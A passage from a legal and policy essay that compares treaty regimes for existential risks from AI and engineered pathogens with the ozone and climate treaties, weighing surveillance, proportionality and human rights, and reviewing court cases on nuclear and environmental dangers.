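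If two rules cover the same subject, the more specific one generally takes priority because it usually takes better account of the circumstances. Lawyers call this principle *lex specialis*. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. The general rule stays in force and fills any gaps in the specific one. According to the International Law Commission, it also applies again if the special regime fails, for example because important members leave.

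A government might therefore argue that an AI treaty had replaced its human rights duties. Just Security reports that China, Russia and other states recently made a similar argument to the International Court of Justice, saying that the climate treaties were a specialised regime that superseded other obligations. The Court disagreed in its advisory opinion of July 2025. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal's *The ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion and Systemic Integration*, the Court adopted the Commission's principle of reading rules as compatible and found that human rights law and the climate treaties "inform each other". The opinion is not binding, and a future treaty could be worded differently, but a government would now struggle to argue that a safety treaty displaces human rights merely because it is more specific.

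### When a safety treaty and a rights treaty conflict

Suppose an AI treaty requires governments to let inspectors read engineers' private messages and expressly rules out asking a judge first. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. No interpretation can reconcile the two obligations, so a state that has joined both treaties has to choose which one to follow.

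The usual rules may not settle which treaty prevails. A later treaty normally prevails over an earlier one between the same parties, but the Commission found this principle weak where the treaties belong to different fields. It also gave reasons not to prefer the more specific rule, including that this might harm third parties who benefit from the general rule. The engineers are such third parties. If the state cannot comply with both treaties, it risks legal responsibility for breaching one of them.

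Two cases are clearer. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, such as the bans on torture and slavery. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, states' obligations under the Charter prevail over those in other treaties. These obligations include carrying out binding decisions of the Security Council, so if the Council ordered every state to monitor AI laboratories, its order could override the right to privacy, which is not a peremptory norm.

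In practice, much depends on which court hears the case, a question the Commission deliberately left aside. *Slivenko v. Latvia* arose from a 1994 agreement under which Russia withdrew its troops and their families from Latvia. Latvia relied on the agreement to remove a retired officer's wife and daughter, although the daughter had been born there. The European Court of Human Rights held that the agreement could not limit Latvia's duties under the European Convention, and in 2003 it found that the removal had violated their right to private life and home. A court created by a security treaty might have started from that treaty instead of the Convention.

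Even sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council have faced this problem. In 2001 the Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, which obliged states to freeze his assets. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the European measure against him in 2008 because he had not been told the evidence and could not answer it. The following year the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. If an AI or pathogen treaty lacked safeguards, national courts could similarly block its inspections one by one.

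### Surveillance as a remedy

A safety regime could also achieve its aim and still do enormous harm. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what governments would need to do if a technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but there may be a black one that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if people could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

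Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. One critic, in *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is true, but a few could cause one if the weapon were easy enough to make. Deterrence would not stop them, so the state would have to catch them while they were still preparing.

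Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene if somebody behaves suspiciously. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Since a black ball might appear with only hours or days of warning, governments might have to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. A country that refused to take part because it valued privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", as one malicious person there could start a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere.

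In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that ideas like this could help create the dystopias that researchers fear. Governments often respond to danger with what Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex", using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions still support much of American surveillance. In response to the nuclear threat, the country gave its president sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers saw more deaths, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. A government can use the threat of human extinction to justify almost anything.

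They call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", which is not quite fair. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, discusses the danger of despotism and offers no overall judgment. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he writes in its summary for policymakers that general protection against black balls would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". A minister could quote that line without its conditions to justify surveillance.

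Cremer and Kemp's argument is stronger when they ask whether surveillance would work. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also point out that the organisations most likely to create dangerous technologies, such as armed forces and large technology companies, often control the surveillance. They would rather stop some technologies from being developed and have citizens' assemblies examine proposed policies.

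If states banned work on a class of viruses, someone would still have to check whether laboratories were complying, and the less equipment the work required, the more intrusive the checks would have to be. Bostrom is right that some risks may call for serious intrusions. Supporters of a treaty based on human rights can accept this, because privacy is not an absolute right. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the interception.

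Even someone who cares only about existential risk should accept another reason to limit these powers. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. That would fit his definition of an existential catastrophe.

### Emergency powers and ordinary limits

Human rights law lets governments restrict rights in two ways, of which derogation is the more drastic. Under Article 4 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may suspend some rights during a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It must officially proclaim the emergency, suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires, and avoid discriminating solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. It must also tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why.

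The right to life, freedom of thought and the bans on slavery and torture are among the rights that remain in force throughout an emergency. The article on torture also forbids medical experiments on people without their consent, so a government could not force anyone to take part in a vaccine trial, even during an engineered pandemic.

Courts check these claims, although they tend to trust governments about whether an emergency exists. After September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency but found the detention disproportionate, because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free.

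Derogation is a poor basis for a treaty on existential risk. The UN Human Rights Committee expects it to be exceptional and temporary, while the danger from engineered pathogens or advanced AI could last as long as people know how to make them. A government that relied on derogation would have to declare an emergency with no foreseeable end, an outcome Cremer and Kemp fear.

The second way is to place an ordinary limit on a right, and this limit can be permanent. The restriction must have a clear basis in law and serve a legitimate aim. It must be capable of achieving that aim, and there must be no milder measure that would work as well. Its benefits must also justify the harm it does to the people affected. Lawyers call these last requirements necessity and proportionality.

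### Monitoring orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies provide this service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Suppose a treaty requires every supplier to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, verify customers' identities and report suspicious orders to a national authority.

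Preventing a deadly pandemic is plainly a legitimate aim. The legal basis is harder to get right because scientists need to know which genetic sequences they may order, while a complete public list of the dangerous ones could help an attacker. The treaty could publish the criteria for listing sequences and let an independent reviewer see the full list.

How well monitoring works depends on how many suppliers take part. An attacker could divide a sequence among several companies, or order it from a country without checks. A national law that people can evade so easily does little to protect life, which weakens its justification for intruding on privacy. A treaty that covered nearly all suppliers and let them compare suspicious orders would protect life better, so the same intrusion would be easier to defend under human rights law.

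The necessity test would rule out much of the surveillance a cautious government might want, such as reading every biologist's email or keeping harmless orders for decades in case they became relevant. Software can do the first check, so officials need to see only the orders it flags. Some screening systems can even compare sequences in encrypted form, so that whoever runs the check doesn't see a customer's harmless order.

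The remaining harm to customers seems modest compared with the danger. Most customers are laboratories and companies, whose main worry is commercial secrecy, though an order might contain a patient's genetic information. Wrongly refusing an order could also delay a vaccine. The treaty would need to ban using the data for other purposes, require its deletion after a fixed period and give researchers a quick appeal. With those protections, monitoring would probably pass.

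Derogation might be appropriate if somebody had already released an engineered virus. A government could then stop all deliveries of related DNA for a few weeks and search laboratories without the usual warrants. It would have to restore the normal rules once the emergency ended.

The Panopticon would almost certainly fail the same tests today, since nobody has shown that a black ball exists or that milder measures cannot deal with it. But if almost anyone could kill billions of people, a court might well find universal monitoring necessary. Proportionality offers less protection as the threat grows, and extinction is the greatest threat. The requirement that governments produce evidence that a measure works, and the rules that allow no exceptions, would then matter more. Bostrom imagines that, after the destruction of several cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent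 people for every real plotter, but the UN Human Rights Committee holds that detainees must be able to challenge their detention in court even during an emergency.

### What a combined treaty would contain

No state has proposed a full treaty of this kind, but its main clauses follow from the problems above.

| Clause | What it could provide | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | States are acting to protect the right to life | Some governments deny that this right covers private threats |
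| Safeguards | Inspectors need independent authorisation and may use data only for safety | Delay could give a violator time to hide evidence |
| Complaints | People harmed by inspections, or by a failure to inspect, can go to an independent panel | Governments dislike outside judges, and companies could use the panel to stall |
| Review | Intrusive powers expire after a few years unless the parties renew them | Rivals may not trust a regime that could lapse |
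| Conflicts | The treaty leaves existing human rights duties in force | Some parties have not accepted those duties |

The preamble is the easiest part of a treaty in which to refer to human rights, and states did so in the Paris Agreement on climate change. Judges may use a preamble to interpret a treaty, but it creates no duties by itself. The Oviedo Convention on biomedicine and the Council of Europe's AI convention go further by including human rights in their binding articles.

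A complaints clause would have to make any international agency that employs inspectors answerable to the panel, because human rights treaties bind states. Otherwise, an engineer whose private files an inspector had copied might find that the agency was immune from lawsuits and that the engineer's own government denied responsibility. *Human Rights in Global Governance* examines what happens to human rights when they apply to institutions beyond the state, for which they were not originally designed.

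The main objection to this view is that every added clause gives some government a reason not to sign. China might sign a narrow agreement to prevent loss of control over AI but reject one that let its citizens complain about surveillance. The United States might reject the same clause, as it has rejected individual complaints under the Covenant. If the danger is close, a year spent negotiating privacy could do more harm than the clause would do good.

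This is a strong argument against an ambitious list of rights, but a weaker one against basic safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention has more than 190 parties, and its rules for short-notice inspections let a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization's members revised in 2005, require full respect for human rights in disease control. Such limits also serve governments' own interest in keeping commercial and military secrets from foreign inspectors.

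Even if the new treaty left out human rights, parties to the Covenant would still have to respect the Covenant when they carried out the treaty, and their courts could still block inspections that violated it. Negotiators could put the limits on inspectors in the main text and the complaints procedure in an optional protocol, as states did with the Covenant in 1966. China and the United States could then join the treaty without accepting complaints, although their citizens would have less protection than people in countries that signed both.

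## How environmental law separated from human rights law and was later joined to it again

Supporters of separate treaties for existential risk often cite the treaties that protect the ozone layer, which do not mention human rights. Supporters of using human rights law can cite recent opinions in which the Inter-American Court and the International Court of Justice treated climate change partly as a matter of rights. Both groups draw on the same history, which began in 1972 with a statement about rights.

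### The right that states almost declared

The United Nations (1972) adopted a declaration at its Stockholm conference on the environment. Under Principle 1, people have "the fundamental right to freedom, equality and adequate conditions of life" in an environment that permits a life of dignity and well-being, and a responsibility to protect that environment for present and future generations.

Earlier drafts of the Stockholm Declaration were much clearer about a right to a healthy environment. *The Stockholm Declaration on the Human Environment* (Sohn, 1973) traces how the wording changed. Seven governments, including those of Colombia, Denmark and Singapore, wanted the declaration to begin with everyone's right to a wholesome environment. The United States proposed "a right to a healthful and safe environment", with air, water and food reasonably free from contamination. In 1971 the working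 group provisionally agreed that "everyone" had a right to a safe, healthy and wholesome environment.

Five developing countries then wrote the softer version that went to Stockholm. There, thirteen African states tried to add the right to life and a condemnation of colonialism and apartheid. The conference accepted a form of the condemnation but left the right to life out of Principle 1. Sohn, a Harvard law professor who attended as an observer, thought the drafters should have stated the right to an adequate environment plainly. He also regretted that "everyone", the word in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, had become "man", which could mean each person or mankind as a whole.

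Governments retreated for several reasons. Switzerland objected that an individual right to a healthy environment did not fit some national constitutions, including its own. The conference's preparatory committee thought that relations between a state and its citizens were mainly a matter for national law. According to a United Nations drafting history (2012), states generally agreed that the declaration would not be binding, but disagreement over whether to recognise an individual's need for a satisfactory environment slowed the drafting.

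Sovereignty and economic development caused the most disagreement. Critics of the first draft called it "anti-developmental" and complained that it did not give priority to each state's sovereignty over its own environment. As Sohn recounts, one draft required states to hold air, water and land "in trust" for future generations. After objections that this restricted sovereignty and discriminated against developing countries, the drafters replaced it with a general statement that natural resources must be safeguarded, which did not specify by whom. The conference also postponed a principle on informing other countries about activities that might harm their environment, and referred it to the General Assembly.

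### Why the treaties that followed left rights out

Over the next twenty years, states made treaties on dumping waste at sea, trade in endangered species, pollution from ships, air pollution across borders and hazardous waste. These treaties set duties between governments and give individuals no right to a healthy environment. The 1992 climate convention does include a right to promote sustainable development, but it belongs to the parties to the convention, meaning states. The Rio Declaration of the same year says human beings are "entitled to a healthy and productive life in harmony with nature" but avoids calling this a right.

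Environmental law separated from human rights law partly for practical reasons. Each government accepts a limit on sulphur emissions because its neighbours accept it too, and officials can measure compliance in tonnes. A right to a healthy environment does not specify how much oil a ship may discharge. Scholars of environmental law also doubted that anyone could define the right. Günther Handl was sceptical of a general environmental right for this reason in 1992. Alan Boyle warned that rich and poor countries would disagree about what counts as a satisfactory environment, so the right would lack the universal meaning that people expect of human rights. Some environmentalists objected that human rights protect nature only when its destruction hurts people.

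These are good reasons for keeping technical limits out of human rights law, but weaker ones for keeping rights out of environmental treaties. At Stockholm, governments were mainly protecting their sovereignty and industries, and nobody had tested whether a treaty works better without rights in it.

The separation was also incomplete. The African Charter of 1981 gives all peoples a right to a satisfactory environment. The Aarhus Convention, which mostly European governments signed in 1998, lets members of the public obtain environmental information, take part in decisions, go to court and complain to a compliance committee. The convention's stated aim is to help protect the right of every person, in present and future generations, to live in an adequate environment. Britain declared on signing that it understood this right as an aspiration, but the procedures still bind it. Aarhus is probably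 the best existing model for including rights in a treaty on dangerous technologies.

### How the ozone treaties work

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. States signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, and two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists had still not established that CFCs caused this loss when states signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

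The Protocol controls how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes, with consumption defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Governments can work this out from factory and customs records, without measuring what leaks from every refrigerator. They weight each chemical by its power to destroy ozone compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. A tonne of halon 1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11.

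At first, richer countries promised only to freeze their CFC use at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The Protocol could start weak because parties can adjust the limits on a chemical it already covers without a new round of ratification. They first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. The parties have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because a government that holds out knows it could be outvoted.

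Two other features encouraged countries to join. Parties may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the Protocol, or import goods that contain them, such as refrigerators, from those countries, so a country that stayed out lost most of its market. In 1990, the parties also created a fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, and its committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the richer countries had agreed to pay.

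The parties usually respond to a violation with help before punishment. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, they restricted its exports of the chemicals while donors paid to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. In 2018, scientists discovered a more serious violation. Air measurements showed, without any factory inspections, that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

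Countries have phased out about 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. In 2022 the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because it depends so much on the weather. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The next one was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, said the hole could have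 been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. Scientists at both agencies still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

The Protocol has gaps too. It exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, and these are leaking more than scientists expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years, into the 2070s. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the WMO fears that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery.

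But the regime has also adapted to dangers its founders did not have in mind. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the parties agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The scientific panel now also studies how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone, as NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes.

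### Why the climate treaties have achieved less

States modelled the structure of their climate treaties on the ozone treaties. They agreed a framework convention in 1992 and then the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set binding emissions limits for richer countries only. The United States never ratified Kyoto and Canada withdrew, so the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own target. Governments must submit a target, report on progress and submit a new target every five years, but they have no binding duty to meet their targets.

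Many governments neglect even the procedural part. Health Policy Watch reported that in 2025 only 60 parties, fewer than a third, submitted or announced new targets by the deadline, and that only seven members of the G20, the group of large economies, were likely to meet their own 2030 targets with existing policies.

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest annual emissions report. The Programme now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5°C, the most ambitious goal in the Paris Agreement. To keep the excess as small as possible, states would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Their current pledges, if carried out in full, would cut them by 11 to 15%. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming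 Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) gives projected warming this century as 2.6°C with the pledges and 2.8°C with current policies.

This is still an improvement. Dawn notes that the world was heading for about 4°C of warming when states adopted the Paris Agreement. Emissions have grown about half as fast since 2016 as they did in the previous 25 years, though some of that slowdown is due to cheaper solar panels and batteries rather than the treaty.

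Differences in costs and benefits for the United States help explain why the same form of treaty gave a weaker result with the Kyoto Protocol than with the Montreal Protocol. Cass Sunstein, a critic of precaution, compared the two in 2007. On the estimates he used, Montreal would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. The country would still have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs alone, with no treaty, so it was never in a prisoner's dilemma and had reason to cut whatever others did. Kyoto would have cost it $325 billion for benefits of $12 billion. Later studies put the damage from warming much higher, but American politicians had figures like these in front of them when they rejected Kyoto.

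The industries also differed. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the replacements. Nearly the whole economy depended on fossil fuels, and in 1997 most of the alternatives were expensive.

The climate treaties also lack some of the Montreal Protocol's tools. They don't ban trade with non-members, and because the parties never agreed on voting rules, they decide by consensus. James Dawes, a human rights scholar who was a delegate at the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, writes in *The future of human rights* that India and China threatened at the last moment to abandon the whole pact unless the others weakened a pledge to phase out coal, and the others gave in. Under Montreal's voting rule, a large enough majority could have overruled them. But India and China might then have left the treaty, as the United States has twice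 left the Paris Agreement, most recently in January 2026. UNEP estimates in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* that the second departure alone adds about 0.1°C to projected warming.

Voting rules and trade bans help when most governments already want the result, but they could not have made the Kyoto Protocol attractive to a government that expected to lose $300 billion from it.

### The return of rights

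People who were disappointed by the climate treaties turned to human rights. In 2005 a group of Inuit petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, arguing that US emissions were destroying their way of life. The Commission declined to consider the petition, but small island states soon began raising climate change as a human rights issue at the UN.

Campaigners wanted the Paris Agreement to mention human rights in one of its binding articles. Governments moved the reference to the preamble, where they acknowledge that states should "respect, promote and consider" their human rights obligations when they act on climate change. This wording seems to concern the side effects of climate policy, such as a dam that displaces a village, more than a state's failure to adopt one.

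The UN Human Rights Council recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment soon afterwards, in October 2021, by 43 votes to none, with China, India, Japan and Russia abstaining. The General Assembly followed in July 2022 by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Neither resolution is binding. The United States voted for the second but stated that it did not recognise any change in international law. By then more than 150 countries had recognised the right in some form in their constitutions, laws or regional treaties. The wording was close to what the United States had proposed fifty years earlier, before the Stockholm conference.

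Three international courts then gave advisory opinions on climate change. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave the first, in May 2024, based on the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which is not a human rights treaty. It held that greenhouse gases count as marine pollution under the convention, so states must take all necessary measures to control them, with a stringent standard of due diligence. The drafters had finished the convention in 1982, before most governments paid attention to global warming. Courts can therefore interpret an environmental treaty to cover a new danger, much as they do with human rights treaties.

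The Inter-American Court went furthest in its Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 of July 2025, which recognised a human right to a healthy climate. The Court also held that a peremptory norm, of the same kind as the ban on torture, forbids human conduct that could irreversibly upset the natural balance on which the life of species depends. No other international court has come so close to a legal ban on causing extinction. However, the Court's reasoning is about ecosystems, and other courts may not accept that such a norm exists.

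The International Court of Justice gave its opinion later the same month. All fifteen judges agreed that states have a stringent duty of care towards the climate under both customary law and the treaties. They considered a healthy environment inherent in the enjoyment of other human rights. Three Cambridge lawyers interviewed in Verfassungsblog's *Once the Lawyers Move In, You Know the Problem Is Serious* (2026) note that the Court treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal agreed by the parties to the Paris Agreement. The Court left open how a government's freedom to choose its own target affects its duty of care.

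National courts began to use the opinion within months. In January 2026 the District Court of The Hague relied on it in a case about the Netherlands' duties to the Caribbean island of Bonaire. Mexico's Supreme Court cited it the next month, together with the Inter-American opinion, to support precaution and reversing the burden of proof in environmental cases. The International Court of Justice had declined to reverse that burden in *Pulp Mills*.

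The European Court of Human Rights mentioned the opinion in October 2025, in a case Greenpeace brought against Norway. The court held that a state assessing a new oil project must count the emissions from burning the oil abroad. A court could apply the same reasoning to a government that lets a company release an AI model to users in other countries.

Several of the governments with the most to lose have resisted the opinion. At the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, some countries called any reference to it in one of the texts a "deep, deep, deep red line". The United States dismissed "misguided claims of international legal obligations". When Vanuatu, the Pacific state behind the request for the opinion, brought a follow-up resolution to the General Assembly in 2026, American diplomats reportedly urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw it. Vanuatu gave up a proposed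 register of climate damage and softened the language on fossil fuels. The final version asks the UN Secretary-General to report on ways to improve compliance but does not assign responsibility.

The Cambridge lawyers concede that none of this will by itself make a major emitter act against what it sees as its short-term interest. They expect the effect to build up through national courts, which is plausible in countries whose governments comply with court rulings. It is too early to look for that effect in emissions figures.

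The courts also depended on the treaties they were supplementing. A judge needs a standard to find that a government has done too little, and in climate cases that standard is usually the Paris temperature goal and the reports of the UN's climate science panel. A court hearing a claim about extinction from AI would have neither an agreed limit nor an official body of science with comparable authority.

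### How far AI and biotechnology resemble ozone and climate

| | Ozone | Climate | Advanced AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm crosses borders | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people lose control of a system | Yes, if contagious |
| Producers | A few chemical companies | Almost everyone | A few leading companies | Many laboratories |
| Substitutes | Available within years | Expensive at first, now often cheap | Weaker or narrower systems | Safer research, for some purposes |
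| Warning | Gradual | Gradual, with possible sudden shifts | Possibly none | Possibly none |
| Military value | Little | Some, as fuel | High | Some |
| Pace of change | Slow | Slow | Very fast | Fast |
| Measurement | Air samples | National statistics and satellites | Chips and electricity, but not abilities | Difficult in small laboratories |

AI looks most like the ozone case in its small number of producers, which should make a treaty easier. But AI companies, unlike the makers of CFCs, are at the centre of a military rivalry. Druzin and colleagues cite competitive Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba as a sign that the AI race has become a contest between states. AI companies also have no equally profitable replacement to sell if governments forbid the most capable systems. Pathogen research is more like climate change, because so many laboratories would have to comply.

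A more serious difference is how much warning governments get. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could begin with modest cuts because they had time to tighten the limits as evidence mounted. The ozone layer can also recover. If a framework convention on AI left stricter rules until after the first disaster, it might be too late to adopt them. A smaller accident might alert governments in time, as the Antarctic ozone hole did, but a treaty should not depend on one.

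Measurement is also harder. Illegal CFC-11 was detected in the air over the Pacific, thousands of kilometres from some of the factories, but training a dangerous model leaves no such trace. An engineered virus might show up in hospitals or sewage, but only after its release.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure would suit AI well if it ran faster. The ozone panel publishes a full assessment every four years, and a rule about computing power could be badly out of date by then. An expert body for AI could review the limits every few months, and the parties could agree beforehand to accept small changes unless a large majority objected. Governments would find this harder to accept than the adjustments for refrigerants, because each change might affect their armed forces.

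On Sunstein's figures, the United States had a reason to cut CFCs even if it acted alone, but it stood to lose from Kyoto. Similarly, a government that believed its own AI companies might cause human extinction would have a reason to stop them even if its rivals carried on. It would also want a treaty, because it would still face the danger from abroad. A government that thinks the risk is tiny sees only the disadvantage of falling behind, so it would expect to lose from restraint, as the United States did from Kyoto. Better evidence about the danger may therefore help an AI treaty more than clever drafting would.

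Countries that are already convinced could act without the others. In 2026, 57 countries with about a third of the world's economy met in Santa Marta, Colombia, to plan a move away from fossil fuels. The organisers did not invite China, India, Russia or the United States. Such a group can still reduce its own emissions, and any reduction helps. A similar group for AI without China and the United States would exclude most leading developers, although it could deny them some of the equipment they need.

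### Whether to separate the two or combine them

The history supports a separate regime for setting technical rules and checking compliance. States eliminated CFCs without recognising a human right to an intact ozone layer, and no court could have written the phase-out schedule. The climate treaties had a similar structure but far weaker results, so a separate regime is not enough on its own.

Environmental law began with treaties and added rights half a century later. This order is often taken as a model, though it was mostly an accident of politics in 1972. People harmed by climate change can still use the new opinions, because they are alive and the damage is gradual. Adding rights only after a treaty has failed would be useless against extinction, because no one would be left to use them.

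It would be better for states to negotiate a General Assembly resolution and a technical treaty at the same time, though not necessarily in the same document. The dispute about individual rights slowed the Stockholm negotiations and produced vague wording, and a similar dispute could delay limits on AI or pathogens. A resolution declaring that the right to life covers protection from extinction would be much easier to obtain than a binding clause. The treaty could include adjustable limits and trade measures like those in the Montreal Protocol, and public complaints on the model of the Aarhus Convention for states willing to accept them. Judges would then have both a recognized right and a numerical standard for applying it before the danger arrived.

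## Whether rights claims can cover unlikely catastrophes and people not yet born

A recognised right and a numerical limit are of little use in court unless somebody can bring a claim. Since 1980, people have asked human rights bodies and constitutional courts to protect them from radioactive waste, nuclear tests, an ageing reactor, a particle accelerator and climate change. Most lost, often before anyone had examined how serious the danger was. A claim about extinction would face the same obstacles, as well as the problem that many of the people it is meant to protect do not exist yet.

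### Victim status, imminence and causation

To have victim status, a claimant must be directly affected. This requirement bars an *actio popularis*, a complaint on behalf of the general public. A real threat of injury can be enough to meet it, but a danger that threatens everyone equally is hard to fit within it, because no claimant can show that they are affected differently from anyone else.

Judges may consider imminence, or how soon a harm is expected, when they decide whether someone is a victim, and again when they decide whether the state should have acted by now.

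Causation is the link between the harm and what the state did or failed to do. A government accused of failing to regulate an AI company would probably argue that a foreign company would have built the same system anyway.

The earliest of these cases was decided on the rule that claimants must first try the courts of their own country.

### Radioactive waste and nuclear tests

Between 1945 and 1952 a state-owned company, Eldorado Nuclear, dumped radioactive waste in Port Hope, a town of 10,000 people in Ontario. Residents who knew nothing about it later used material from the dumps to build houses. By 1980 about 200,000 tons of waste remained in the town at eight "temporary" sites, one about 100 yards from the public swimming pool. A resident known as E.H.P. complained to the UN Human Rights Committee on behalf of herself, 129 neighbours who had authorised her, and the town's present and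 future generations.

The Committee's reasoning in its 1982 decision, published in Cambridge University Press' *International Environmental Law Reports*, was more sympathetic to E.H.P. than the outcome. The Committee said that the case raised serious issues about the duty to protect life, and accepted that she could speak for herself and the 129. Because she represented living people, it did not think it needed to decide whether anyone could complain for future generations, and treated her mention of them as an "expression of concern". She lost because she had not first sued the owners of the sites or the government in Canada. She had argued that a lawsuit would take too long, and that radiation injuries appear so late that nobody could yet prove one.

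The UN Human Rights Committee's *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996) concerned underground nuclear tests. In June 1995 President Chirac announced a new series of tests on two South Pacific atolls, and France carried out six. Two residents of Tahiti said the tests endangered their lives through cancer and contaminated fish, and that further damage to the rock could cause a catastrophic accident. They asked the Committee to request a halt until independent experts had found the tests safe. The Committee declined at two successive sessions.

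The Committee said that a victim must show either that the state's conduct has already harmed their enjoyment of a right or that there is "a real threat" of such harm. It was not satisfied that the two residents had shown either. It noted that their claim about a catastrophic accident was "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said that it could not tell whether the claim was correct. The scientific disagreement was thus a reason for the claimants to lose, although under the precautionary principle such disagreement does not excuse a state for doing nothing.

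The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, reached the same result when a third Tahitian brought the dispute to it. According to European Sources Online, the Commission held that "mere suspicion or conjecture" was insufficient, and that it was not its job to judge the scientific reports. *Radiological Risk Imposition as Environmental Violence* describes how even people who did fall ill after French tests still struggle to get redress, because it is hard to prove which cancers radiation caused and because the authorities created or tolerated gaps in the information.

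### The reactor at Mühleberg

*Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, began when ten people living within five kilometres of a nuclear power station objected to a new operating licence. The station had run since 1971, and they said it had serious, irreparable construction defects. The Swiss government considered more than 28,000 objections, dismissed them all, and allowed the station to produce 10% more power. No court could review the decision, so the ten complained under Article 6 of the European Convention, the right to a fair hearing, rather than under the right to life.

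Switzerland argued that the ten villagers were not victims because the consequences were too remote. The judges unanimously rejected this, since the government itself had accepted the ten as proper objectors. But the judges held by twelve votes to eight that Article 6 did not apply, because the villagers had not shown that they themselves faced a serious danger that was "specific and, above all, imminent".

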